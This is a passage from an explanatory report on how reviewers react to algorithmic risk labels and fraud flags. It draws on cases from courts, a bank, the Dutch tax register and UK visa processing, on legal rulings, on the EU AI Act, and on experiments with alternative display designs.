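Angelova and colleagues found that the simple mid-Atlantic tool predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. For the study of labels, it matters more whether people react to a newer system in the same way. A judge who knows that "high" stands for 14 points on a familiar checklist may trust it more, or less, than the same word from a model that nobody in the courtroom can explain. COMPAS is closer to such a model, since it has hundreds of inputs and the way it combines them is not public.

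Records of real decisions also have gaps, whereas a laboratory researcher knows exactly what was on the screen. Kentucky's court data, for example, don't include what the officer told the judge on each call, so Albright had to infer the 80% figure.

### How the effect can change with repeated use

Judges may respond differently to a label after they have seen it many times. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found an example in Virginia, where judges could use risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores influenced sentences, but judges appeared to use them less over time.

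Part of the reason may be that the scores measured only one of the things the judges had to consider. Angelova and colleagues point out that the law lets judges pursue several aims at sentencing, whereas bail concerns only the risk of misconduct. A 19-year-old might have a high risk of reoffending and still seem less blameworthy than a man of 40. A judge who notices that following the score would often mean harsher sentences for young people may gradually stop consulting it.

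*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that help describe such changes. Suppose caseworkers who have never used a tool decide 70% of cases correctly, while equally experienced caseworkers seeing it for the first time get 76% right. Caseworkers who have used it for six months get 72% right with the tool, and 67% on a day when it is switched off.

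| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 76% − 70% = +6 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 72% − 76% = −4 points |
| Global | Long use against no use | 72% − 70% = +2 points |
| Skilling | Tool removed after long use, against no use | 67% − 70% = −3 points |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An agency that tested this tool for one day would expect a gain of 6 points and eventually get 2. Its staff would also have become worse at doing the job without the tool. The signs could equally be reversed. If people need time to learn what "moderate" means in practice, a label may do harm at first and become useful later.

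Few experiments look for these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. In many trials, researchers randomly choose which cases to show the output for, so the same person judges some cases with it and some without. What that person learns from the tool can then affect their unaided decisions. One such trial of a judge's pretrial release decisions found no sign that seeing the output in one case affected the judge's decision in the next, but the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

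Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some reviewers the tool throughout, never giving it to others, and having the rest gain or lose it at different times. Researchers could then measure all four effects, but they would need more reviewers to estimate the global effect with the same precision.

Natural experiments that measure a jump at a cut-off also show only how reviewers respond with the experience they have at the time. Kentucky had used versions of its checklist since 2006, so most judges had probably heard "low" and "moderate" many times before Albright's data began, but the recommendation was new. Measuring the jump separately for each period would show whether the recommendation's effect lasted, if there were enough cases near the cut-off.

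Reviewers may also learn the wrong lesson from experience, because they see only some of their mistakes. A judge who releases a defendant labelled "moderate" will hear about it if he is arrested again, but when she detains one labelled "high", she never finds out whether he would have caused any trouble if released. After years of this, she may be confident that the label "high" is reliable without having had a chance to see it fail. A caseworker who investigates every flagged claim gets better feedback about false alarms, but not about fraud among the claims that nobody checks.

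Reviewers can also tire of frequent warnings. Liu and colleagues give the example of a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, it produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Staff who learn that most alerts are false alarms may start ignoring them, including the correct ones.

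If a tool's benefit shrinks over several months, reviewers may have started accepting every output, or they may have stopped reading the outputs. Accuracy figures alone don't show which has happened, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the people who use the tool as well as measuring their decisions.

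## Fraud and suspicion flags at work: interviews, inquiries and court rulings

Records from courts and schools show what happened after a reviewer saw a label, but not how the reviewer understood it. Interviews can help show how reviewers understood labels, and official inquiries can trace what a flag led to after it entered an agency's files.

### A priority mark at a bank

Gerlings and Constantiou held their 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021, while the European bank was testing its model on money-laundering alerts. They spoke to investigators, developers, model validators, risk managers and the capacity planners who assign the alerts, so only some interviewees could describe how the model affected their own investigations.

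The bank's software checks each transaction against 70 to 100 fixed rules and generates an alert when one matches. The model scores some of these alerts. In one test, investigators could see a low, medium or high label as well as the score. One investigator had never looked specifically at the numbers but said that the three-level scale "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert", and took alerts labeled high more seriously. One interview can't show how common this is, but it suggests that some reviewers will ignore a score if there is a label beside it.

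Another investigator thought the mark could help some colleagues decide but could also bias them. Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that investigators make little effort when the score is low and more when it is high. They rely on what people told them and have no records of how long each alert took or how many criminals went unnoticed. If the score is accurate, it makes sense to spend more time on high-risk alerts. Low scores are more worrying, because an investigator who searches less will find less and then close the alert, which makes the score look correct.

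Some staff didn't know what the model's scores meant. One capacity planner said "I don't know the meaning of the scores" and couldn't recall any documentation. The scores measured how unusual an alert was, but staff saw them as a level of risk. A customer who has just sold a house, for example, may receive a very unusual payment without doing anything suspicious. A planner also feared that investigators would waste time trying to work out why an alert had a high score.

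The developers had plenty of information about the model, but it was of little use to investigators. One developer doubted that accuracy scores or performance curves would help them much. An investigator described looking at where a customer lives and shops and how they normally behave. An explanation for investigators would have to refer to facts like these.

The planners, however, depended on the ranking to hand out the most suspicious alerts first, so that the bank could report them to the authorities sooner. When one planner heard that an update might remove the score from the screen, they replied, "Don't take it away". Gerlings and Constantiou suggest hiding the score from investigators or adding an explanation that investigators can relate to their work.

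The bank could show the ranking to planners and hide it from investigators, but investigators might still infer it from the order of their work. If planners always hand out the highest-scoring alerts on Monday, investigators will soon realise that Monday's alerts are the suspicious ones. Planners could prevent this by mixing some low-scoring alerts into each batch, but this would delay a few urgent ones.

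The display also changed who was responsible. Developers were responsible for the result when the software closed low-scoring alerts by itself. When it only marked the alerts, investigators made the final decision and became responsible for it, even though nobody had explained to them how the model reached its score.

### The Dutch register of fraud signals

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority, which also paid out benefits, kept a register of suspected and proven fraud called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the register in detail. The register contained 542,284 entries, known as signals, about at least 244,273 people.

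Many signals came from anonymous tips, police reports or other authorities' requests for information rather than from a model. Others came from selection rules that picked out tax returns and benefit applications for checking. The register is therefore evidence about suspicion flags in general, and only partly about flags produced by algorithms.

Each signal contained a person's citizen service number, the tax or benefit concerned and the year. Nearly all also had notes of up to 8,000 characters. Staff could record whether the signal had led to a correction, a fine or a criminal penalty, but they seldom did. About 1,500 signals were about people who were themselves victims of fraud.

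More than 5,000 employees had access until May 2019, when the tax authority checked who needed it and cut the number to about 1,300. Some could read the note and the attached documents. Counter staff could only look up whether a person's number was in the register, so they would have got the same answer for a victim of identity fraud as for a proven fraudster.

The fuller record could also be misleading. When staff uploaded tax returns that the selection rules had picked out, they ticked a box marked "fraud" by default. An employee explained that the department corrected about 80% of these returns because people couldn't prove the expenses they had claimed, but acknowledged that an incorrect return isn't necessarily fraud. In the largest of the register's four tables, about 181,000 signals (46.9%) had the box ticked. Some of the people flagged may have committed fraud, but a colleague reading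 an entry couldn't tell a proven case from a box ticked by default.

Suspicions also stayed in the register after investigators dismissed them. Two of the three main departments that entered signals didn't normally record what their investigations found. One employee gave the example of a tip about a neighbour with a big car. Staff thought nine out of ten such tips were untrue, but they registered them anyway.

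An employee who added a signal saw how many times the person was already in the register. According to an internal assessment, the idea was that one tip should be disregarded, but two could be a reason to investigate. Two independent tips are stronger evidence than one, but entries in the register weren't always independent. A resentful neighbour can write twice, and someone with a chronic illness may trigger the same selection rule every year by claiming high medical costs.

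Being in the register could lead staff to examine a return by hand instead of letting the computer process it, or to ask for more evidence. The authority also automatically refused some people's requests for a payment plan because they were listed. Three risk models for VAT returns used a listing as a warning sign, so an unproven tip could contribute to a new high score. A reviewer who then saw both the score and the listing might have counted the same tip twice.

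Most people on the list didn't know they were on it. One standard letter said only that the tax authority had received the person's return and needed more information to assess it. Someone who receives such a letter can send receipts, but can't respond to a false tip they haven't been told about.

The regulator thought it "not inconceivable" that staff saw the register as a list of potential fraudsters, especially because some users could see only whether a person was listed. The inference is reasonable given the register's name, its manual and the way it worked, and the regulator also interviewed some of the register's users. But the regulator didn't compare how staff treated the same person with and without a listing, so the size of the effect of a listing is unknown.

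The regulator found that the register had no clear purpose or sufficient legal basis, contained inaccurate information, kept data for too long and was poorly secured. In April 2022, it imposed fines totalling €3.7 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). According to Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022), the amount reflected the seriousness and duration of the violations, the number of people affected and the tax authority's earlier breaches of privacy law.

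After the register was switched off, it was still unclear what should happen to the information in it. In advice on a later system for handling fraud signals, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2022) warned the minister to make sure staff didn't use old incorrect or discriminatory information to assess new signals. The regulator saw some progress but still considered the safeguards insufficient. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023), a junior finance minister, acknowledged that the tax authority should never have used the register.

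### Red, amber and green visa applications

In 2015, the UK Home Office began using a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high, based on a series of yes-or-no questions about each application. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the independent inspector of Britain's borders and immigration system, examined how two offices used the tool.

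The Home Office defined red applications as high risk and "appearing to have a greater likelihood of refusal". The colour was therefore partly a prediction of what the officer reading the application would decide. An officer who refused an application because it was red would have made that prediction come true.

The table shows visit visa decisions in Croydon in January and February 2017. The times assume that an officer works seven and a half hours a day and meets the daily target exactly.

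| Rating | Applications | Visas granted | Daily target per officer | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 75 | 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 25 | 18 minutes |

Officers granted nearly half of the red applications, so a red rating didn't mean automatic refusal. But red applications were probably weaker to begin with, so the table can't show whether the colours influenced officers' decisions. Officers in Croydon granted 72% of red applications to settle in the UK but only 62.5% of amber ones. They don't seem to have simply followed the colours, although Bolt doesn't give the number of applications behind these percentages.

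The colour also determined how much time an officer was supposed to spend on an application, so even an officer who did not treat the colour as evidence would have had less time for green applications than for red ones. With six minutes for a green application, an officer had little chance to find a problem that the tool had missed. In Istanbul, officers averaged 137 decisions a day in November 2016, or just over three minutes each.

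Managers concentrated their checks on decisions that went against the colour, that is, refusals of green applications and approvals of red ones. Croydon had more than 3,600 of these in two months and only five managers to check them. Officers who granted an amber or red application also had to keep copies of the relevant documents, which in Croydon they had to photocopy themselves. Refusing a red application meant less paperwork and less chance of questions from a manager. These are small examples of the personal costs in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

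The checks could also make the tool look more accurate than it was. If an officer wrongly granted a green application or wrongly refused a red one, the decision matched the colour, so managers were unlikely to examine it. They were much more likely to find mistakes by officers who had disagreed with the tool.

Bolt warned of confirmation bias, in which officers look for evidence that supports the rating and give too little weight to evidence against it. He didn't measure this, but he observed that managers seemed to use the rating to defend certain decisions that inspectors disputed. Staff said the rating was usually right and that they understood it was only a guide. The immigration law website EIN quotes a later report by the inspector, which found that officers didn't automatically refuse red applications. It was less clear whether they judged green ones on their merits.

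Staff in Croydon described an accident that could have provided better evidence. They said some applications that would have been rated green were rated amber because one question had been temporarily deleted. Bolt mentions only the extra work this caused. Comparing refusal rates for those applications with rates for similar ones still rated green would have shown the combined effect of the amber label and the extra checks that came with it.

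The tool's own bias was a separate problem. It used applicants' nationality to help determine their rating (Neal, 2023, *An inspection of visit visa operations*). In 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove challenged it in court as racial discrimination. They also argued that it contained feedback loops. For example, if officers check applicants more closely because their nationality has a poor record, they may refuse more of them. If those refusals count towards the record, the next applicants of that nationality will look even riskier. The Home Office suspended the tool on 6 August 2020 in response to the case.

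### From "high risk" to "complex"

The replacement sorted visit visa applications by complexity, using four criteria: the applicant had travelled to or lived in certain countries in the past five years, would spend no more than 10% of their yearly income on the trip, had worked for the past two years (or had a sponsor who had), and planned to stay for less than a month. Staff classed applications that met at least three criteria as "non-complex" and gave them to junior officers. They classed the rest as "complex" and gave them to more senior officers.

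The label "complex" describes the work an application requires, not a suspicion about the applicant. It also determines who does that work, so a difficult case should reach someone with more experience. But experienced officers probably know that people with unstable jobs or little travel history are more likely to be labelled complex, so they may still read the label as a sign of risk.

In October 2021, after the label changed, the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities that could face closer examination. It relied on a ministerial authorisation, which lets officials apply extra scrutiny by nationality where this would otherwise be unlawful discrimination.

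Neal's inspectors examined 100 applications from November 2022 and visited two offices. They found that officers generally decided applications on their individual merits and considered the evidence properly. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new label improved decisions, because Bolt's inspectors had chosen their sample differently and other working practices had changed in the meantime. Neal also found that the Home Office wasn't routinely checking how well the new sorting worked.

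### Which harms a different display might have prevented

The Dutch and British cases combine at least three ways a flag can harm someone, and only one depends directly on what the reviewer thinks after seeing the flag.

| Cause of harm | Dutch register | Visa tool | Would changing the display help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label influences the reviewer | Staff may have seen everyone listed as a potential fraudster | Officers may have looked mainly for evidence that fitted the colour | Possibly |
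| The information behind the label is wrong or biased | Staff ticked "fraud" without proof and left disproved suspicions in place | Nationality affected the rating | Only if the reviewer can see the fault and correct for it |
| A rule attaches consequences to the label | The authority refused some payment plans automatically | Officers had less time for green applications | No, unless the rule also changes |

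When the tax authority automatically refused someone a payment plan, a clearer explanation on an employee's screen would not have helped that person, because no employee was considering the request. Similarly, an officer who has six minutes to decide may not read a detailed explanation.

Investigators could compare manuals, databases and staff testimony, so the inquiries are good evidence of how harm happened, but they don't show how often. The Dutch register covered at least 244,273 people, but not all of them suffered consequences, and when the regulator published its report other researchers were still trying to establish who had.

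These cases also can't show how reviewers would have behaved with a score or an explanation. The bank study comes closest, since its staff had a score as well as a label, but Gerlings and Constantiou didn't compare investigators who saw different displays.

### Systems that tried to limit the effect of a flag

Amsterdam's welfare pilot and the DWP, Britain's benefits department, handled a flag's influence on staff differently. Amsterdam divided each case among three people and planned to train staff not to rely too heavily on the model, so its staff evidently knew that a model was involved.

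Dividing the work gives several people a chance to notice a mistake, but they may not judge the case independently. The first employee might pass on a doubtful case because a colleague will investigate it. The investigator might then assume that the first employee found something suspicious. The official who decides the case may then mistake the model's label for the considered opinion of two colleagues.

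The DWP, by contrast, doesn't tell employees which requests for benefit advances its model referred, and it mixes control cases in with them. This is close to what Gerlings and Constantiou suggested for the bank's investigators, because the system can use the ranking to select cases without showing it to the reviewer.

Including only a few control cases does little to reduce suspicion. Suppose the model flags 90 of a team's 100 referrals and 20% of those are fraudulent, while the other 10 are control cases with a fraud rate of 2%. An employee who knows these figures but can't tell the groups apart should expect about 18% of referrals to be fraudulent, only slightly less than the 20% they would expect among explicitly flagged cases. To reduce suspicion much further, the department would have to include many more control cases, which would take up staff time and delay payments to honest people.

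But the arrangement also allows a fairer test of the model. If employees can't tell which requests the model flagged, the flag can't directly influence what they find, so the department can compare how often they find fraud among the flagged requests and among the others. Researchers would have trouble making this comparison with the Dutch register, where the word "fraud" in someone's record sometimes meant only that a rule had selected their tax return.

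Withholding the reason also has a drawback, because an employee who doesn't know what the model detected may never ask the claimant about it. It takes experiments to determine whether hiding a model's conclusion improves decisions overall.

### Warnings beside a risk score: *State v. Loomis*

Courts and legislators have also had to decide how much a reviewer may rely on a label and what the reviewer should know about it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a drive-by shooting. A report to the sentencing judge included bar charts from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which showed a high risk of reoffending on all three scales. The judge mentioned this when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison.

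Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the assessment because the company kept its method secret. The court upheld his sentence but ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence.

The court also required written warnings in any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. The report must tell the judge that:

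- the company has refused to disclose how it weights the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin;
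- its developers didn't design it for sentencing.

These warnings give judges reasons for caution but no way to decide how much weight the rating deserves. A judge still doesn't know what share of people rated "high risk" reoffend, or whether this defendant was barely above the cut-off. One judge may therefore ignore the rating while another discounts it only slightly, and both can say they took the warnings into account. The warnings are also much the same in every report, so judges who see them every week may stop reading them.

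### When a score counts as the decision: the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency seems able to avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision after seeing the model's output.

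The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

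The EU court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The EU court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender wouldn't normally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

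Under this ruling, how much a score influences the reviewer is a legal question as well as a psychological one. If caseworkers almost always follow a label, their involvement may not be enough to keep the case outside Article 22. But the court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A pattern like Croydon's, where officers approved nearly half of the red applications, would be harder to classify than one where nearly every low score led to a refusal.

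A high rate of overrides doesn't prove that people are using good judgement. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better to follow the algorithm. An organisation could make its decisions worse by encouraging staff to override a score more often just to show that they weren't drawing strongly on it.

Strong reliance on a score isn't always illegal. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, if there are safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

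### Over-reliance in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

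*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that high-risk uses under the EU AI Act include recruitment and migration management. Public authorities' use of AI to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits is also high-risk, so the rules would probably apply to a model like Amsterdam's. The UK is outside the EU, so the Act doesn't govern the Home Office's handling of visa applications or the DWP's benefit checks.

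These duties haven't yet taken effect. They were due in August 2026, but a law amending the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 doesn't specify whether a reviewer should see a score, a label or an explanation. A "high risk" label would be hard to interpret correctly without further information, but a provider might argue that a manual and a training course are enough. Punzi and colleagues observe that the Act imposes detailed obligations but gives providers limited practical guidance on how to meet them. They propose a checklist of questions for companies building recruitment systems, but have not yet tested it empirically.

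Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since Fysh and Bindemann's participants followed labels even after being told to ignore them. A provider could warn every caseworker about over-reliance and still leave them with a flag they can't check.

The problem is worse when companies build their products on another company's model. Punzi and colleagues give the example of a recruitment system that uses an outside company's language model to read CVs and score applicants. The developer is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but may not get enough technical information from the model's supplier to do so. The employer may therefore struggle to oversee the system and have little to tell an applicant who asks for a meaningful explanation of the decision under Article 86 of the Act.

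## Experiments on other ways to show the output

A company designing a screen under Article 14 can choose whether the reviewer sees a word or a number. It can also list the reasons for a label, leave out the conclusion, or withhold it until the reviewer has formed a view. Researchers have tested several such designs, mostly on invented or past cases rather than in working offices.

### Listing what the model detected

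A caseworker who can see which facts led to a flag can check them and reject the flag if one is wrong or has an innocent explanation. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a task close to fraud detection.

The model first checks an email for six named features, called concepts, such as time pressure, a problem alert or a request to reply. It then combines the six results into a label, "fraudulent" or "legitimate". The label depends only on these results, so a list of the concepts found shows the reader everything that went into it.

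The researchers randomly assigned 363 people to four displays and asked each person to classify ten emails. In a second experiment, 342 people used the same displays to tell two species of sparrow apart in photographs, with concepts such as a striped chest. In both experiments, the model was right about eight of every ten items.

| What participants saw | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
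|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, every kind of help improved accuracy, and the differences between the three kinds could be due to chance. But when the model was wrong, participants who saw the concepts classified 68% of emails correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This 13-point gain adds less than 3 points to overall accuracy because the model was wrong about only a fifth of the emails. On the remaining emails, the published figures imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people reject wrong labels without making them more likely to reject correct ones.

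That result only just reached statistical significance, and each participant saw just two emails that the model had misclassified. It also didn't recur with the birds, where the concepts gave no reliable advantage when the model was wrong. Participants who saw the concepts for the birds did reliably outperform those with no AI, while participants who saw only the label did not.

Some participants could correct a concept, for example by telling the model that a bird had a striped chest, and see whether the label changed. They did this mainly where the model had made a mistake. With the birds, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of the people who had this option never used it. Those who used it classified 86% of the birds correctly, reliably more than people who saw only the label, who classified 79% correctly.

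The people who changed concepts may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out the inactive participants had no comparable effect with the emails. They suggest that a concept works best when people can easily agree whether it is present. It is easier to see whether a chest is striped than to decide whether an email conveys time pressure. Similarly, a caseworker could easily check "four addresses on file" on a benefits screen but would have trouble checking "unusual pattern of moves".

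### Explanations that argue for the label

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong label. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to judge whether short news extracts leaned left, right or neither way. After each answer, participants saw a label from GPT-4o with an explanation, then answered again. The explanation was one sentence for half of the participants and three bullet points for the rest.

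An article's political leaning can't be judged fully objectively, so the study used the AllSides website's rating of the article's publisher as a reference. When GPT-4o's label matched the reference, the share of participants' answers that also matched it rose from 68% to 76%. When GPT-4o's label differed from the reference, the share fell from 26% to 18%. Participants' confidence rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale in both cases.

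Participants who read the longer explanation changed 37 of their 186 answers, compared with 14 of 186 for those who read the single sentence. The extra detail didn't make people more selective. Those who read the longer explanation changed 12 answers to the reference label when GPT-4o's output matched it, and changed 13 away from it when the output didn't match.

No group saw the label alone, so the fall from 26% to 18% combines the effects of the label and the explanation. The comparison between long and short explanations is also slightly confounded, because GPT-4o generated a new label with each explanation and gave 8 of the 60 articles different labels in the two versions. Participants still changed more answers with the longer explanations when the researchers excluded those articles. Two trained researchers, working separately, matched the reference for only 90% and 82% of the articles,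 so some of the answers that differed from it were reasonable readings.

The emails and the news extracts may have produced different results because they came with different kinds of explanation. A reader can compare a list of detected concepts with the email. GPT-4o's longer explanations were more one-sided, since the researchers had told it to justify its label with "the strongest and most obvious indicators". Similarly, a caseworker who reads that frequent moves suggest an attempt to avoid detection gets only one interpretation, while "four addresses on file" leaves the interpretation open. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of explanation on the same cases, so this remains a plausible guess.

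### Evidence without a conclusion

When a display gives no verdict, the reviewer has to weigh the facts. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such a display with 35 medical staff, most of them surgeons. Participants listened to reports on 12 simulated trauma patients and had until 30 seconds after each report ended to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

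For three patients, participants had no help. For another three, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings as they came up in the report. For the remaining six, the display also gave risk estimates and recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

Compared with no help, the information alone raised the odds of a correct decision by 26%, which could easily be due to chance. Information with recommendations raised the odds by 80%, a reliable improvement. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that leaving out the recommendations made decisions worse.

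It is also unclear how much the recommendations themselves contributed. In about a third of the decisions for which the system had a recommendation ready, participants had moved on to the next patient before it appeared. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 of 203 decisions after a correct recommendation appeared, and to the wrong answer in 2 of 71 after an incorrect one. They may have resisted the wrong advice because most had already decided.

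Leaving out the recommendation may be more useful for training. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people made decisions about nutrition. Participants who saw the AI's explanations without its recommendations learned more than those who had no AI. When participants instead received a recommendation after making their own decision, they showed no gain in learning. This result resembles that of the blood-cell experiment, in which novices who saw only the model's categories learned almost nothing about how certain to be.

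A display without a verdict still needs to give the reviewer useful information. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed eight pieces of information for doctors treating sepsis, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. They observed six intensive-care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using different combinations. In one prototype, after the doctor selected a treatment plan, the screen showed the patient's estimated risk of needing a further drug under that plan and how often doctors had chosen the plan for similar patients.

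Different information helped the doctors at different points in their reasoning, sometimes to resolve contradictions in a patient's record and sometimes to consider alternatives. They valued information that was relevant to the question they were working on and added to what they already knew. Similarly, a review tool could show a caseworker who selects "no further action" how often similar claims later turned out to be fraudulent. A think-aloud study can show how people use information in their reasoning, but it can't establish that the doctors chose better treatments.

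### Asking for the reviewer's view first

People who see an answer before thinking about a case may keep their own judgment too close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. To prevent this, a designer can delay the label or require the reviewer to enter a provisional decision before it appears. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing*.

Mastrianni and colleagues review earlier tests of cognitive forcing, including experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and Fogliato and colleagues (2022). It can make people less likely to accept an AI recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is correct. Participants in both medical and non-medical settings also considered systems with cognitive forcing less useful.

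Rejecting more advice, good and bad alike, helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model. Deciding before seeing the label also doesn't prevent it from influencing the reviewer later. In Pesapane's study, radiologists assessed the mammograms before seeing the wrong categories, and still abandoned a correct answer in about a third of cases.

The time people have also affects how they use the output. Mastrianni and colleagues describe three experiments on this. In one by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw a prediction at the start and moved further from incorrect predictions when they had more time. In one by Cao and colleagues, people decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, and more time made them more willing to give up their own answer and accept it. In one by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the recommendation first, with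 similar accuracy. None of the participants were experts in the task, but an office with a long queue could face the same trade-off between speed and an independent first opinion.

Recording a caseworker's opinion before showing the flag also helps the agency see when the flag affects decisions. If the caseworker enters "no concern" before seeing the flag and "investigate" afterwards, the flag probably changed the decision. The agency can then count how often such changes uncover a real problem.

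### Withholding doubtful outputs

A system can also withhold output that is likely to mislead. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that a reviewer who sees no output will decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

The clinicians read about patients admitted to hospital with severe breathing problems. For each patient, they decided whether to treat each of three diseases: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have more than one. The clinicians assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI model scored each disease from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar running from "unlikely" to "likely".

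One group saw every score. The researchers hid all the wrong predictions from the other group, along with a few correct ones to make the system more realistic. The screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each hidden score. The table covers only the diseases whose scores the researchers hid from the second group, along with comparable decisions made without AI.

| Measure | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
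|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a disease the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a disease the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores restored some of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw wrong scores, and it reduced unnecessary treatment to the level without AI. But clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the diseases that were present. This was reliably more than without AI and about as many as when they saw the wrong scores. For these patients, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

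Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, much as readers may trust a headline that carries no warning. The visible scores may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. A clearer message might not solve the problem, because clinicians in this group had to confirm before starting that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers.

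Experience with such tools might help. Among clinicians who had never used one at work, the rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher with hidden scores than without AI, while among those who had, it was 2 points higher. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the researchers didn't design the study to compare these groups.

The experiment has other limits. Everyone treated the patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between these cases and the later ones. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real system would have to estimate which scores are wrong, and it would still show some of them.

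Similarly, a benefits caseworker who is used to seeing flags might see a message that the model could not assess a claim and treat the claim as cleared, even though the model has provided no evidence either way.

### Letting the model handle the clear cases

Another arrangement leaves the reviewer out of cases where the model is confident. Agarwal and colleagues used the first stage of their fact-checking experiment to work out which statements to assign to people. For each probability the model could give, they compared the accuracy of people who saw that probability with the accuracy of following the model.

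The model alone did better when its probability that a statement was true was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people did better between those values. The best arrangement therefore used the model's answer in the confident cases and passed the rest to people, along with the model's probability.

People gave their own judgement too much weight, and they also put in less effort when the model's confidence was high. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the screen showed a probability of 1 than when it showed 0.50.

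The September 2024 test confirmed the main predictions. Dividing the statements between people and the model was more accurate than leaving all of them to the model. But once the model had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others made no detectable difference, because a probability near 0.50 gives a fact-checker little information. For an agency in a similar position, deciding which cases reach a reviewer could matter more than choosing the label.

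The limits of 0.33 and 0.69 apply to a task in which both kinds of mistake were equally bad and nearly two-thirds of the statements were true. In the invented benefits office, only 1% of claims were fraudulent, so almost every case that a calibrated model could settle confidently would be an honest claim. The agency could pay unflagged claims automatically, though it would miss the few frauds among them. It could not automatically reject flagged claims, because most of those were honest too.

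### Showing several possible answers

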